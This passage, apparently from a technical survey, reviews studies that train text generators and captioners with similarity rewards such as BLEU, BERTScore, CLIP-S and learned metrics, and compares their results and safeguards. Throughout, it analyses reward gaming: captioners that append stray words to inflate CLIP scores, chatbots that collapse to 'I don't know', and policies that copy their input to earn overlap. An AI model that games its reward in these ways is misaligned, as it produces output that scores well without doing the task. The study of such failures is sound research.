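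Combining rewards makes each of these shortcuts less effective. The reply "I don't know" avoids a toxicity penalty but gets no reward for asking a question. When Saleh and colleagues trained on all five rewards together, word-level training reached a quality rating of 2.89, compared with 2.84 for the starting model, but diversity fell from 4.43 to 3.67. Reply-level training reached 2.91 for quality and 4.26 for diversity. Combining the rewards prevented the collapse in quality that came with the question reward, but only part of the loss in diversity.

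### Training towards the recorded reply

Very few studies train an open-ended chatbot with only BLEU or similarity to a reference as the reward, so the prediction that such a reward makes conversation bland rests mostly on theory and on evidence from other tasks. Ramamurthy and colleagues included DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, in their comparison of training algorithms. Other studies are closely related but don't isolate the effect of such a reward.

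Hao, Liu and Mou (2022), in *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation*, used BLEU to evaluate a chatbot but took the reward from a model trained on likelihood. Let $f(y_{<t}, v)$ be that model's score for the word $v$ after the words $y_{<t}$, before it converts the scores to probabilities. The reward for each word is its own score minus the best score available at the next step. Pairing each word's score with the best score available at the same step gives the total for a full reply of $T$ words:

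$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = f(y_{<1}, y_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big[ f(y_{<t}, y_t) - \max_v f(y_{<t}, v) \big]$$

Each bracketed term is at most zero, and equals zero when $y_t$ is the model's most probable token. The reply with the highest reward is therefore the one that the likelihood-trained model would produce by greedy search, even if that reply is "I don't know".

Four-word BLEU on DailyDialog rose from 3.69 to 4.30 after training with this reward on a million extra messages from film subtitles. The higher score does not show that the replies became less dull, because any preference against dull replies in the reward was already in the original model. Hao and colleagues also warn that more than 20 per cent of the usual DailyDialog test examples are identical to training examples. One earlier system had a BLEU of 11.01 with the duplicates and 2.29 without them, so some published scores mainly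 reflect memorised replies.

In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speak as a film character, using similarity to a reference reply as only one part of the reward. Given a clip, profiles of the two speakers and the conversation so far, the model describes the scene, reasons about it and writes the character's next line. The reference replies are original film dialogue or new lines that another language model wrote for the same scenes.

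GRPO training combined four rewards, each standardised within the group of samples. BERTScore between the new line and the reference had a weight of 1, as did a reward for following the required format. The other two rewards, each with a weight of 0.8, measured how well the description matches the video and how much the description and reasoning raise the probability of the reference line under a frozen model. The reasoning could raise that probability by simply stating the answer, so Wang and colleagues removed reasoning sentences that copy the answer and subtracted a penalty for copying. Training also included a KL penalty.

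Another language model, GPT-5-mini, scored the results. The average score for natural conversation rose from 72.1 after supervised training to 74.8 after the better of two reinforcement-learning runs, and the score for staying in character in a way that suits the scene rose from 66.5 to 70.4. BERTScore evidently did not ruin the dialogue in this setting. A clip, a profile and a conversation narrow down the next line far more than a single message does, so the reference is a better target here than in casual chat. However, these scores reflect all four rewards together, and a judge that grades lines individually would not detect whether a character kept giving similar lines.

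## Training on embedding similarity

Unlike an overlap reward, an embedding-similarity reward can give credit for a paraphrase that shares no words with the reference. Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) argued this in *Beyond BLEU*, adding that embedding similarity separates good candidates from bad ones more finely than BLEU does. Whether it also avoids the other failures of overlap rewards depends on which differences between texts the encoder captures.

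### What an encoder can miss

Researchers usually train sentence encoders to give related texts similar vectors and unrelated texts different ones. An encoder can do this well by encoding the topic and the main things a text mentions. Training does little to make it encode word order or grammar unless the data include texts that differ only in those respects. Encoders also distinguish names poorly, because names such as "New York City" and "Los Angeles" occur in the same kinds of sentence and so tend to get similar vectors.

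*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer built from small language models. The scorer infers the instruction that probably led to a response, then rates the response by how similar the inferred instruction is to the real one. Wang and colleagues tested nine similarity measures with four models on a benchmark that asks for the best of four responses, where random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. Word-level F1 had the highest average accuracy, at 37.4 per cent, followed by BERTScore at 36.1 per cent. The cosine between whole-text embeddings reached only 27.7 per cent.

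The gap between F1 and BERTScore is small. BERTScore was slightly ahead with one of the four models, and the F1 version's accuracy varied by about two points between runs. The near-random result for whole-text embeddings is clearer, but it came from RoBERTa-Large, a general language model. An encoder trained to compare sentences might have done better.

After checking examples by hand, Wang, Brahman and colleagues suggested that embeddings score instructions too highly when they are related but different. In one pair, the first instruction asks for three causes of the French Revolution and the second for an overview that focuses on the causes. As worded in the paper, the two have an F1 of 0.53 with articles excluded, but an embedding score may be much closer to 1.

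F1 has the opposite fault of penalizing changes in phrasing that barely affect the meaning. Compared with "plan a weekend in New York City", the instruction "suggest a two-day itinerary for New York City" has an F1 of only 0.46, while "plan a weekend in Los Angeles" has 0.55. F1 probably did better in the experiment because the instructions were short and a wrong name or number mattered more than a change of phrasing. The experiment used the similarity measures only to choose among existing responses. When the researchers trained a model with the method, they used F1.

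### Captions that match the image

Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, took reference captions out of the reward altogether. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, whose developers trained it on image–text pairs from the web so that matching pairs have similar vectors. The reward for a caption $y$ of an image $I$ is

$$\text{CLIP-S}(I, y) = 2.5 \cdot \max\big(\cos(e_{\text{image}}(I),\, e_{\text{text}}(y)),\ 0\big)$$

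The captioner first had 15 rounds of likelihood training on COCO photographs, then 25 rounds of self-critical training on one of several rewards. To measure how specific the captions were, the researchers gave each caption to a retrieval model and counted how often the model ranked the right photograph first.

| Training reward | CIDEr | CLIP-S | Right photograph first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
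| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIP-S | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr and CLIP-S | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIP-S and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

The retrieval model found the right photograph from human-written captions 29.5 per cent of the time. It did much better with the CLIP-trained captions, but it was a version of CLIP, so the result doesn't show that a person could find the photograph more easily from the machine's caption than from a human one.

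A second test gives more independent evidence. For each of 1,000 images, five people described the background, the objects and the relations between them. Captions contained 13.1 per cent of the words in the background descriptions after CIDEr training and 20.8 per cent after CLIP training. This measures recall, so some of the gain may come from longer captions.

The CLIP-trained model's captions were also malformed. For a photograph of aircraft outside an airport window, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIP-trained model mentioned rows of planes and fog, then ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". Its caption for a street full of cyclists ended in "motion stance p". Both endings contain "motion", which suggests that the word raised the score for many photographs whether or not anything in them was moving, though two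 examples are too few to establish this.

Cho and colleagues argue that low CIDEr scores partly reflect correct details missing from the references, such as a blue sign in the photograph of the cyclists. This can explain only some of the fall to 11.2, because the version with a grammar reward also described such details, including the blue sign, and scored 71.0.

These captions failed differently from a chatbot's "I don't know" because the target was different. A similarity reward favours vague text when many references are possible for the same input, as in the calculation where all the replies shared a direction. Here the target is the photograph, which the captioner receives as input. Each correct detail can move the caption's vector closer to the image's, so a caption that would suit any airport is a poor choice. But CLIP was never trained to model language, and the training objective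 had no other term to keep the captions grammatical.

Adding CIDEr to the reward kept the captions close to the references but lost most of the gain in retrieval, probably because CIDEr differs much more between captions than CLIP-S does. The CLIP-trained captions score 0.10 higher on CLIP-S than the CIDEr-trained ones, but 1.14 lower on CIDEr (which is conventionally multiplied by 100 in results). At roughly equal weights, CIDEr therefore determines which captions get the higher combined reward.

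### Teaching the encoder about grammar

The grammar reward comes from a small network that Cho and colleagues attached to CLIP's text encoder. They made ungrammatical examples by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in the reference captions. The network, which they call a grammar head, takes the vector of a caption and estimates the probability $g(y)$ that the caption is an intact one. They trained it together with the text encoder, keeping CLIP's original objective and leaving the image encoder unchanged. The captioner's reward was then

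$$R(I, y) = 2 \cdot \text{CLIP-S}(I, y) + g(y)$$

Captions from the model trained on the CLIP reward alone have a CLIP-S about 0.07 higher than captions from the model trained on this combined reward. That difference adds roughly 0.13 to the combined reward, whereas the grammar term can vary by a full point. Stray words at the end of a caption therefore lower the total reward, provided that the grammar head classifies them as an error.

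It evidently did in most cases. The stray endings disappeared from the paper's examples, and the retrieval score stayed above that of human captions. The model described the aircraft as "parked on a wet airport terminal", which is grammatical and mentions the rain but wrongly places the plane on the terminal. Recall of background details was 21.8 per cent, slightly higher than with CLIP-S alone, so the extra words produced by the CLIP-S-only model had not helped on that test.

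The reward scores a caption without a reference, but it was trained on human captions, which served as the grammatical examples and were altered to make the ungrammatical ones. This training may also have shifted the encoder towards the style of COCO captions. Comparing the five rewards does not separate that shift from the effect of $g(y)$, so both may have contributed to the rise in CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0.

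Ten people compared captions for 50 images from another dataset. Overall, they preferred the CLIP-and-grammar model in 51.0 per cent of comparisons and the CIDEr-trained model in 30.8 per cent, with ties in the rest. The CLIP-and-grammar model's lead was largest for descriptions of the background (53.9 to 25.4 per cent). Its overall lead over the likelihood-trained model was smaller (49.0 to 41.8 per cent), and a gap that size would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time in 500 independent judgements. These two models were nearly equal on relations between objects (44.6 to 44.2 per cent).

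None of the five questions was about grammar, and the raters never saw captions from the model trained on the plain CLIP reward. The evidence that those captions were bad comes from the examples and the automatic scores, as it did with SPICE.

### Learning from failed captions

Artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones a captioner learns to make, so Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024) used real ones in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*. They first trained captioners on two CLIP-based rewards, CLIP-S and PAC-S. PAC-S uses a version of CLIP fine-tuned on cleaner captions. Both captioners quickly began to repeat words and lose sentence structure. With one choice of image encoder, the CIDEr score was 1.1 for the captioner trained on CLIP-S and 40.7 for the one trained on PAC-S.

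The researchers then fine-tuned CLIP to reject these captions. A training batch had $N$ images, their $N$ human captions, and two failed captions for each image, one from each captioner. CLIP had to match every image to its own human caption among all $3N$ texts. Since a failed caption often mentions the right objects, CLIP could no longer rely on objects alone. The researchers used the fine-tuned CLIP as the reward for a new captioner, called Self-Cap.

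Self-Cap's CIDEr score was 81.4. Its captions had an average of 2.6 repeated words, compared with 11.2 for the CLIP-S captioner and 5.1 for the PAC-S captioner. It also remained specific: the retrieval model ranked the right photograph first for 47.1 per cent of its captions, against 25.7 per cent after CIDEr training. (These figures are not directly comparable with those of Cho and colleagues, who used a different image encoder. With the same one, Self-Cap had a CIDEr score of 72.0 and slightly more repetition than the captioner with the grammar head.)

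The source of the failed captions made a large difference:

| Captions that CLIP learned to reject | CIDEr after training on the new reward |
|---|---|
| Human captions with artificial mistakes | 41.2 |
| From the CLIP-S captioner | 57.3 |
| From the PAC-S captioner | 78.9 |
| From both captioners | 81.4 |
| From both captioners, plus artificial mistakes | 60.4 |

The artificial mistakes imitated the known faults, such as a repeated last word or a caption that stops early, yet adding them made the result worse. Moratelli and colleagues do not explain why. The artificial mistakes may have been so easy to spot that CLIP learned less from the harder examples.

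This method comes close to the second test that Liu, Zhu and colleagues set for a metric, that only good captions should score highly. It finds bad captions with high scores by training on the metric, then lowers those scores. But the researchers did this only once. The new reward may have weaknesses that a longer run would expose, and Self-Cap still wrote phrases such as "a dinner table at restaurant". Without human ratings, the evidence for the improvement is limited to automatic scores and examples.

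### Similarity to a reference text

When the target is another text, the reward can again favour compromises between possible references, but early results were positive. Wieting and colleagues trained models to translate four languages into English, using the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the output and the reference as the reward. Their encoder averaged word-piece vectors, so it ignored word order and gave a sentence written twice the same vector as the sentence written once. They multiplied the cosine by a penalty for any difference in length from the reference, which removed the advantage of writing everything twice. The resulting translations scored higher than those from models trained on BLEU, as measured by BLEU itself, embedding similarity and human ratings.

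In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) replaced ROUGE-L with a BERTScore-type reward. They blamed exact matching for repetitive and incoherent summaries, and on two news datasets human judges preferred summaries from the model trained with the embedding reward. Yan and colleagues also found BERTScore to be a fairly harmless reward in translation, but translation and news summarisation both leave limited room for different answers.

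*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained chat models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters on open-ended questions, using GRPO with a KL penalty. The prompts came from three collections, including questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and each prompt had one reference answer.

They compared ROUGE-L and BERTScore with their own learned metric, PrefBERT, a network of 150 million parameters. PrefBERT reads the reference and the new answer together and predicts a quality rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It had learned to do this from about 19,000 rated answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate the references directly. GPT-4 and four of the paper's authors, who did not know which model had written which answer, rated the results from 1 to 5:

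| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B model | GPT-4, 3B model | People, 3B model | Repeated word pairs, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 4.7% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 8.6% |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 4.6% |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 4.3% |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 8.3% |

Training on BERTScore did not produce the repetition that came with ROUGE-L, but it did not improve the answers. People rated the larger model about the same as before, and GPT-4 rated the smaller model much lower.

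The researchers also describe the answers from models trained with either ROUGE-L or BERTScore as generic. When a prompt asked the models to categorize three AI technologies, they tended to define each technology instead. A definition of machine learning would fit many prompts, so this output is bland in the sense used here, although the evidence is a handful of examples.

Li, Chang and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L and BERTScore gave too weak a signal, because they rose by only 0.05 and 0.25 during training. That explanation doesn't fit the smaller model, which changed a great deal and got worse. A narrow range of scores also need not mean small updates with GRPO.

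The quality of the references may be a better explanation. Many were casual forum answers, and some were probably wrong. Imitating them gave the smaller model a score of 2.57, close to the 2.47 from BERTScore training, which suggests that the reward made the answers more like the references, as intended. PrefBERT also takes the reference as input, but it predicts a rating, so it can give a high score to an answer that is better than the reference and quite different from it.

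The size of PrefBERT's lead with human raters is unclear because the paper's scores conflict. Its overall score of 3.36 can't be the average of its scores on the three collections, which are all higher (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). If those three are right, the lead over BERTScore is about 0.3 rather than 0.13. GPT-4's ratings are biased toward long answers, but this hardly affects the comparison between the model trained on BERTScore and the larger starting model, because their answers were similar in length, averaging 180 and 194 words.

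### A threshold and a language check

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used an embedding reward to improve a 4-billion-parameter model's Tibetan. The tasks were translation between Tibetan and Chinese and writing Tibetan headlines. The researchers trained a sentence encoder on pairs of translations, then measured the cosine $s$ between each output and its reference. Anything at or below a threshold $\tau$ earned nothing, and they rescaled the rest:

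$$R_{\text{sim}} = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau}\Big)$$

They set $\tau$ near the level the model reached after brief supervised training on 5,000 examples. They did this to ignore differences among poor outputs, but a threshold also makes vague text less rewarding relative to specific text. In the example with five equally likely replies, the vague text had an average similarity of 0.60 and a specific reply 0.49. With a threshold of 0.56, close to the starting model's average on translation, the vague text would earn 0.09 and the specific reply 0.20.

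The encoder covered both languages, so an output that mixed them could still score highly if its meaning was right. A second reward therefore checked that the output used only the script of the intended language. It had a weight of 1, compared with 1.5 for the similarity reward.

With both rewards, embedding similarity on translation rose from 0.559 to 0.716 and BLEU from 0.395 to 0.452. On headlines, similarity rose from 0.577 to 0.640 and ROUGE-L from 0.220 to 0.253. The reward therefore also improved word overlap, and there is no sign of the collapse seen with plain CLIP-S.

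Supervised training on all the data did even better on translation, with a similarity of 0.828 and a BLEU of 0.601. Imitating the references therefore raised the similarity used in the reward more than reinforcement learning did. GPT-5.2 also preferred the supervised translations, by 59.2 per cent to 33.5. For headlines, which allow more freedom, it preferred the reinforcement-learning model by 51.2 per cent to 35.1. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its Chinese reading comprehension after the translation training, scoring 47.0 on a benchmark, compared with 41.8 for the supervised model. No people rated the outputs, so it is unknown whether Tibetan readers would agree with GPT-5.2.

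A comparison of rewards on the translation task gave these final similarities:

| Reward | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| Embedding and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.231 |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the language check is essential, because the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese without it. Their comparison only partly supports this, because it doesn't include a run with the embedding reward alone.

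The last result would also be a strange example of reward gaming. Similarity was part of the reward, yet it ended at 0.231, far below the starting model's 0.559. A policy that had learned to exploit the encoder should have produced bad text with high similarity, so the training seems to have gone wrong in some other way. The ranking of the other three rewards is weak evidence of text quality, because it uses embedding similarity, which the winning reward trained on.

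### A reward that barely moved

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fed short texts to a language model, recorded its internal state at the last word, and trained a second model to reconstruct each text from that state alone. The only right answer was the original text. The researchers then improved the second model by direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred output relative to a rejected one. For each text, they sampled eight reconstructions, scored them, and used the best as the preferred output and the worst as the rejected one.

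One version chose the pairs by BERTScore. Others used a language model to check whether the reconstruction gave the right answer to a question about the text's main point (gist) or about a particular fact (detail). On 1,560 new texts the results were:

| Score used to choose pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
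| Gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
| Detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on BERTScore did not raise BERTScore, and it slightly worsened the recovery of content, by amounts small enough to be noise. Because the reward did not rise, this is not a case of over-optimisation, in which the reward goes up while quality goes down. The result also does not show what reconstructions with a much higher BERTScore would look like.

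Training on gist recovered much more of the content, but BERTScore fell by 0.076, so a researcher choosing between the models by BERTScore would have picked a worse one. The language model that judged gist and detail also supplied the training scores for the gist and detail versions, which probably inflated their results. It did not score the pairs for the BERTScore version.

### Targets, encoders and safeguards

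| Encoder | Target | Safeguards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (Cho and colleagues) | Image | None | Specific but malformed captions |
| CLIP with a grammar head (Cho and colleagues) | Image | Grammar score | Preferred to CIDEr training |
| CLIP fine-tuned on failures (Moratelli and colleagues) | Image | Failed captions as bad examples | Specific, with far fewer repeats |
| Averaged word-piece vectors (Wieting and colleagues) | Reference translation | Length penalty | Better human ratings than BLEU training |
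| BERTScore (Li, Chang and colleagues) | Reference answer | KL penalty | No clear gain at 3B, worse at 1.5B |
| Bilingual sentence encoder (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | Reference translation or headline | Threshold, language check | Better than a weak starting model |
| BERTScore (Zhao and colleagues) | Original text | Filter for repetitive outputs | No gain |

The target partly explains the kind of failure. When the target was an image, the captions became more specific but ungrammatical. When the targets were reference answers to open questions, the text stayed readable but was generic or no better than before.

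The choice of encoder affects grammar because it determines how the score treats extra words. BERTScore's precision is an average over the output's tokens, so a stray "motion" that matches nothing in the reference lowers it. With a single vector for the whole text, a stray word lowers the score only if it turns the vector away from the target. This may be why training on whole-text vectors damaged grammar so severely when nothing else in the reward discouraged it, while neither of the recent BERTScore experiments reported broken sentences.

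Training clearly failed with plain CLIP similarity to an image and no check on the caption's form, and with BERTScore against uneven reference answers and a small model. The Tibetan model trained on BLEU and embedding similarity without a language check also failed, for unclear reasons. Most of the successful runs had a safeguard against a specific weakness of the encoder, such as its insensitivity to length, grammar or language. A KL penalty did not prevent the 1.5-billion-parameter model from failing. But the studies also differ in task, model size and training algorithm, which only comparisons within a single study hold constant.

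## Separating the reward from the optimiser and the model

A model trained on BLEU may produce poor text for reasons other than BLEU. The update rule, the starting model, the references and the choice of prompts also affect the result. To isolate the effect of the reward, one can replace BLEU with a score that contains no information about the text and keep everything else the same. Any changes in the output that still occur after training must have a cause other than BLEU.

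### A reward that is always 1

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) compared a BLEU reward with a constant one. They trained a translation model on German–English sentence pairs and then applied REINFORCE to the same data, rewarding each word with the average BLEU score of sampled completions of the sentence. The model's BLEU on new sentences rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with this reward, and to 30.72 when every word earned a reward of 1 instead.

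It may seem odd that a constant reward changes the model at all. Averaged over all possible samples, the update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. But a single update is not zero. Suppose the model gives "house" a probability of 0.9 and "home" 0.1. Sampling "house" raises its score (the number that the softmax converts to a probability) by 0.1 times the learning rate, whereas sampling "home" lowers the score of "house" by 0.9 times the learning rate. The average change is

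$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

but nine updates in ten favour "house". Training samples the next word only a few times for any particular source sentence and partial translation, so in most cases the rare correction never comes. The updates also get smaller as the probability of "house" approaches 1, so a lopsided distribution tends to stay lopsided.

Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect. After training with the BLEU reward, the average entropy of the next-word distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, had fallen from 3.45 to 2.82. BLEU adds to the effect because it is never negative. Without a baseline, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled translation that has any overlap with the reference, though less for a bad translation than for a good one.

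A simulation shows how hard it is to promote an unlikely word. The researchers started from real next-word distributions over 30,715 tokens and trained each one separately. The reward was 2 for the correct word, 1 for each of the ten words that were most likely at the start, and 0 for all others. Even with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 updates only if it had started in second place. When it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose in a million updates. In the translation model, when the first choice was not the reference word, the reference word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

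It is less clear how the peakiness effect would raise BLEU. If training only exaggerated the existing differences between words' probabilities, the most probable word would stay the same at every step, and greedy search would produce the same translation. The gain must come from words with nearly equal probabilities switching rank, or from beam search, which compares whole sentences.

The simulation also treats each context separately, whereas a neural network shares parameters across contexts. Guo and colleagues found captions ending in "with a" after CIDEr training, which shows that reinforcement learning can make an output with negligible initial probability common, at least when training uses a baseline and the same exploit works for many inputs.

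Choshen and colleagues also prove that minimum risk training, which renormalises probabilities within a set of samples, does not maximise the expected reward. Their example is a model with three possible outputs and one adjustable number. The best value for that number is 0.25, but training settles at about 0.295. In this example, the difference lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5605.

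### When there is something to learn

A model that has already trained on a set of translations has little to gain from a second round on the same set. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that this was why the constant reward had done so well. They applied reinforcement learning to translations of TED talks, starting from either a model trained on the same talks or a model trained on 3.9 million sentence pairs from other sources. The BLEU scores on new talks, averaged over three runs, were:

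| Training | Start: same talks | Start: other sources |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| BLEU, minimum risk training with five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, the BLEU reward brought clear gains but the constant reward did not. At the normal learning rate, the constant reward made the translations worse, and the 20.35 in the table is evidently the score of the starting model before this training. At a tenth of that learning rate, the average gain was only 0.09.

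The constant reward increased peakiness the most, raising the average probability of the model's top word by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for BLEU minus a running average. But the constant reward lowered the average probability of the reference word by 0.12, while BLEU minus a running average raised it by 0.10. Peakiness therefore can't account for the gains in the new domain.

The same experiment isolates the effect of the optimiser, because several rows use the same reward and starting model. Subtracting a running average as a baseline nearly doubled the gain from plain BLEU. Minimum risk training did better still, despite the proof that it has the wrong optimum. Results also varied with the sampling temperature. Plain BLEU training reached 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely words, and 21.58 at 1.2.

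The two studies still disagree about the case they both tested, a model that had already seen the data. Choshen and colleagues got a gain of 0.41 from a constant reward, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer got 0.01. Their models, learning rates and ways of assigning rewards to words all differed. Both found only small gains from a BLEU reward in this case, and the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) likewise notes that reinforcement learning rarely improves on strong recent systems.

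Neither study had people rate the translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer show that the reward can move a model towards the references, but ordinary fine-tuning on those references did this even better, with a BLEU of 29.38. The captioning experiments are more useful as evidence that the reward also determines how the text goes wrong. With the same algorithm and captioner, Liu, Zhu and colleagues saw loops when they trained on SPICE and none in their examples when they added CIDEr.

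### Pretrained models with a KL penalty

Optimising a reward should do less damage to a model that already writes fluently and is penalised for drifting from its starting point. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested this on seven tasks with GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and T5 (220 million). They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, and their own variant, NLPO, which restricts the policy to the more probable words under a recent copy of itself. They increased the weight of the drift (KL) penalty when the policy had drifted further than a set target and reduced it when the policy had drifted less.

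They removed the penalty in a task where GPT-2 had to continue a film review in a positive tone. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the continuation was:

| Training | Positive sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO without penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Without the penalty, the reward rose much further, but the text became less natural, as its higher perplexity indicates. Loosening the penalty had a similar, milder effect. This is good evidence that the penalty preserves fluency, although a model trained against a sentiment classifier may learn different shortcuts from one trained against BLEU.

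In the same task, changing how the optimiser discounted the reward did almost as much damage, even with the penalty in place. The usual setup for this task gave earlier words slightly less credit for the final reward. Giving every word full credit, as most reinforcement learning for language models does, raised perplexity from 33.8 to 41.0 and the sentiment score from 0.602 to 0.651.

The penalty can also keep a policy close to a model that performs badly. Ramamurthy and colleagues tested T5 on two tasks, writing a sentence that used a given set of words and describing the highlighted cells of a table. T5 could do neither without training. When they applied reinforcement learning directly, with rewards that included overlap metrics, the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Copying produces some overlap because the references contain the same words, and the penalty kept the policy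 close to the original T5. Supervised training on the task before reinforcement learning reduced the copying. The reward and the algorithm stayed the same, so the difference came from the starting model, which the penalty also used as its reference point.

For English–German translation, the researchers trained with one metric at a time as the reward. After supervised training, a BLEU reward raised BLEU on one dataset from 0.350 to 0.355 and distinct-2 from 0.669 to 0.674, while average length stayed at 20.6 tokens. Diversity did not fall, but the model had barely changed.

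BERTScore did worse as a reward on a second translation dataset. When the researchers applied PPO with this reward to T5 without supervised training, the average output shrank from 18.7 tokens to 11.6 and BLEU fell from 0.308 to 0.174. Distinct-2 rose from 0.470 to 0.541, which would look like an improvement in diversity but probably happened because the outputs were shorter. BERTScore itself fell from 0.870 to 0.839, so the policy was not simply exploiting its reward. The optimiser setup may have contributed, because the model sampled from its ten most likely words in training but used beam search in the test. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that such a mismatch can give high training rewards and low test scores. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because runs with other rewards had the same mismatch and their outputs did not shrink in this way.

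### Dialogue with the penalty

For dialogue, GPT-2 had to write the next line of an everyday conversation from DailyDialog. The reward combined METEOR, with a weight of 0.25, and a score for matching the reference's intent, with a weight of 0.75. A classifier judged intent, such as whether the line asked a question or gave information. Three people rated each of 100 replies per model, and the averages were:

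| Training | Coherence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.84 | 3.20 |
| PPO | 4.18 | 3.32 |
| NLPO | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| Supervised | 3.96 | 3.59 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 3.99 | 3.48 |
| Supervised, then NLPO | 4.13 | 3.58 |

Ramamurthy and colleagues list dialogue among the tasks where people preferred reinforcement learning to supervised training. That is true of coherence, but the supervised model had the highest average rating for quality. The raters also agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, was between 0.11 and 0.25 for all six models, so small differences in their average ratings mean little.

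The ratings show no sign of the collapse that an overlap reward might cause in open conversation, but METEOR supplied only a quarter of the reward. When the reference was a question, any question would meet the criteria for the rest. Because each reply was rated on its own, the ratings also can't show whether replies were similar across conversations.

Replacing only the reward made a modest difference in the task of writing a sentence from given words. One policy used METEOR, an overlap metric, as its training reward, and the other used a model of people's choices between pairs of sentences. New raters preferred the second policy's sentences in 682 comparisons and the METEOR policy's in 587, or 54 to 46 per cent.

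### BLEU as a reward for a chat model

Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU with a much stronger starting model and better references. They first compared BLEU scores with the preferences of people who had judged pairs of chatbot answers on Chatbot Arena, a public website. For 889 prompts, they had other language models write references and counted how often the user had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score.

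BLEU agreed with the users in more than 72 per cent of comparisons with one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 74.2 per cent with five references. Always choosing the longer answer gave 65.1 per cent agreement, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7 per cent. For a reward model with 27 billion parameters, the paper reports 75.6 per cent in one place and 77.6 in another. BLEU with five references therefore trails the larger model by either 1.4 or 3.4 points, and with 889 comparisons each percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points.

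References from a very small model reduced agreement to 60.9 per cent, which is lower than the agreement achieved by choosing the longer answer. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreement was only 69.5 per cent, probably because those references were about 4.5 times as long as the answers. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where people can write the same solution in many ways.

This agreement is far better than BLEU's weak correlation with ratings of Twitter replies. Chat answers are longer, so they contain more n-grams, and many prompts have a factual answer or a required format. In one example, BLEU scored an answer higher for giving the right world population in 2000, partly because the figure 6.1 matched the reference. But the answers all came from existing chatbots, and the results with SPICE showed that agreement on such text doesn't make a metric safe to train on.

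For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts with references, 45 per cent of them written by people and the rest by language models. They selected the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU, and trained on them once with GRPO and eight samples per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on four benchmarks of general instructions. The average scores were:

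| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model (8B) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

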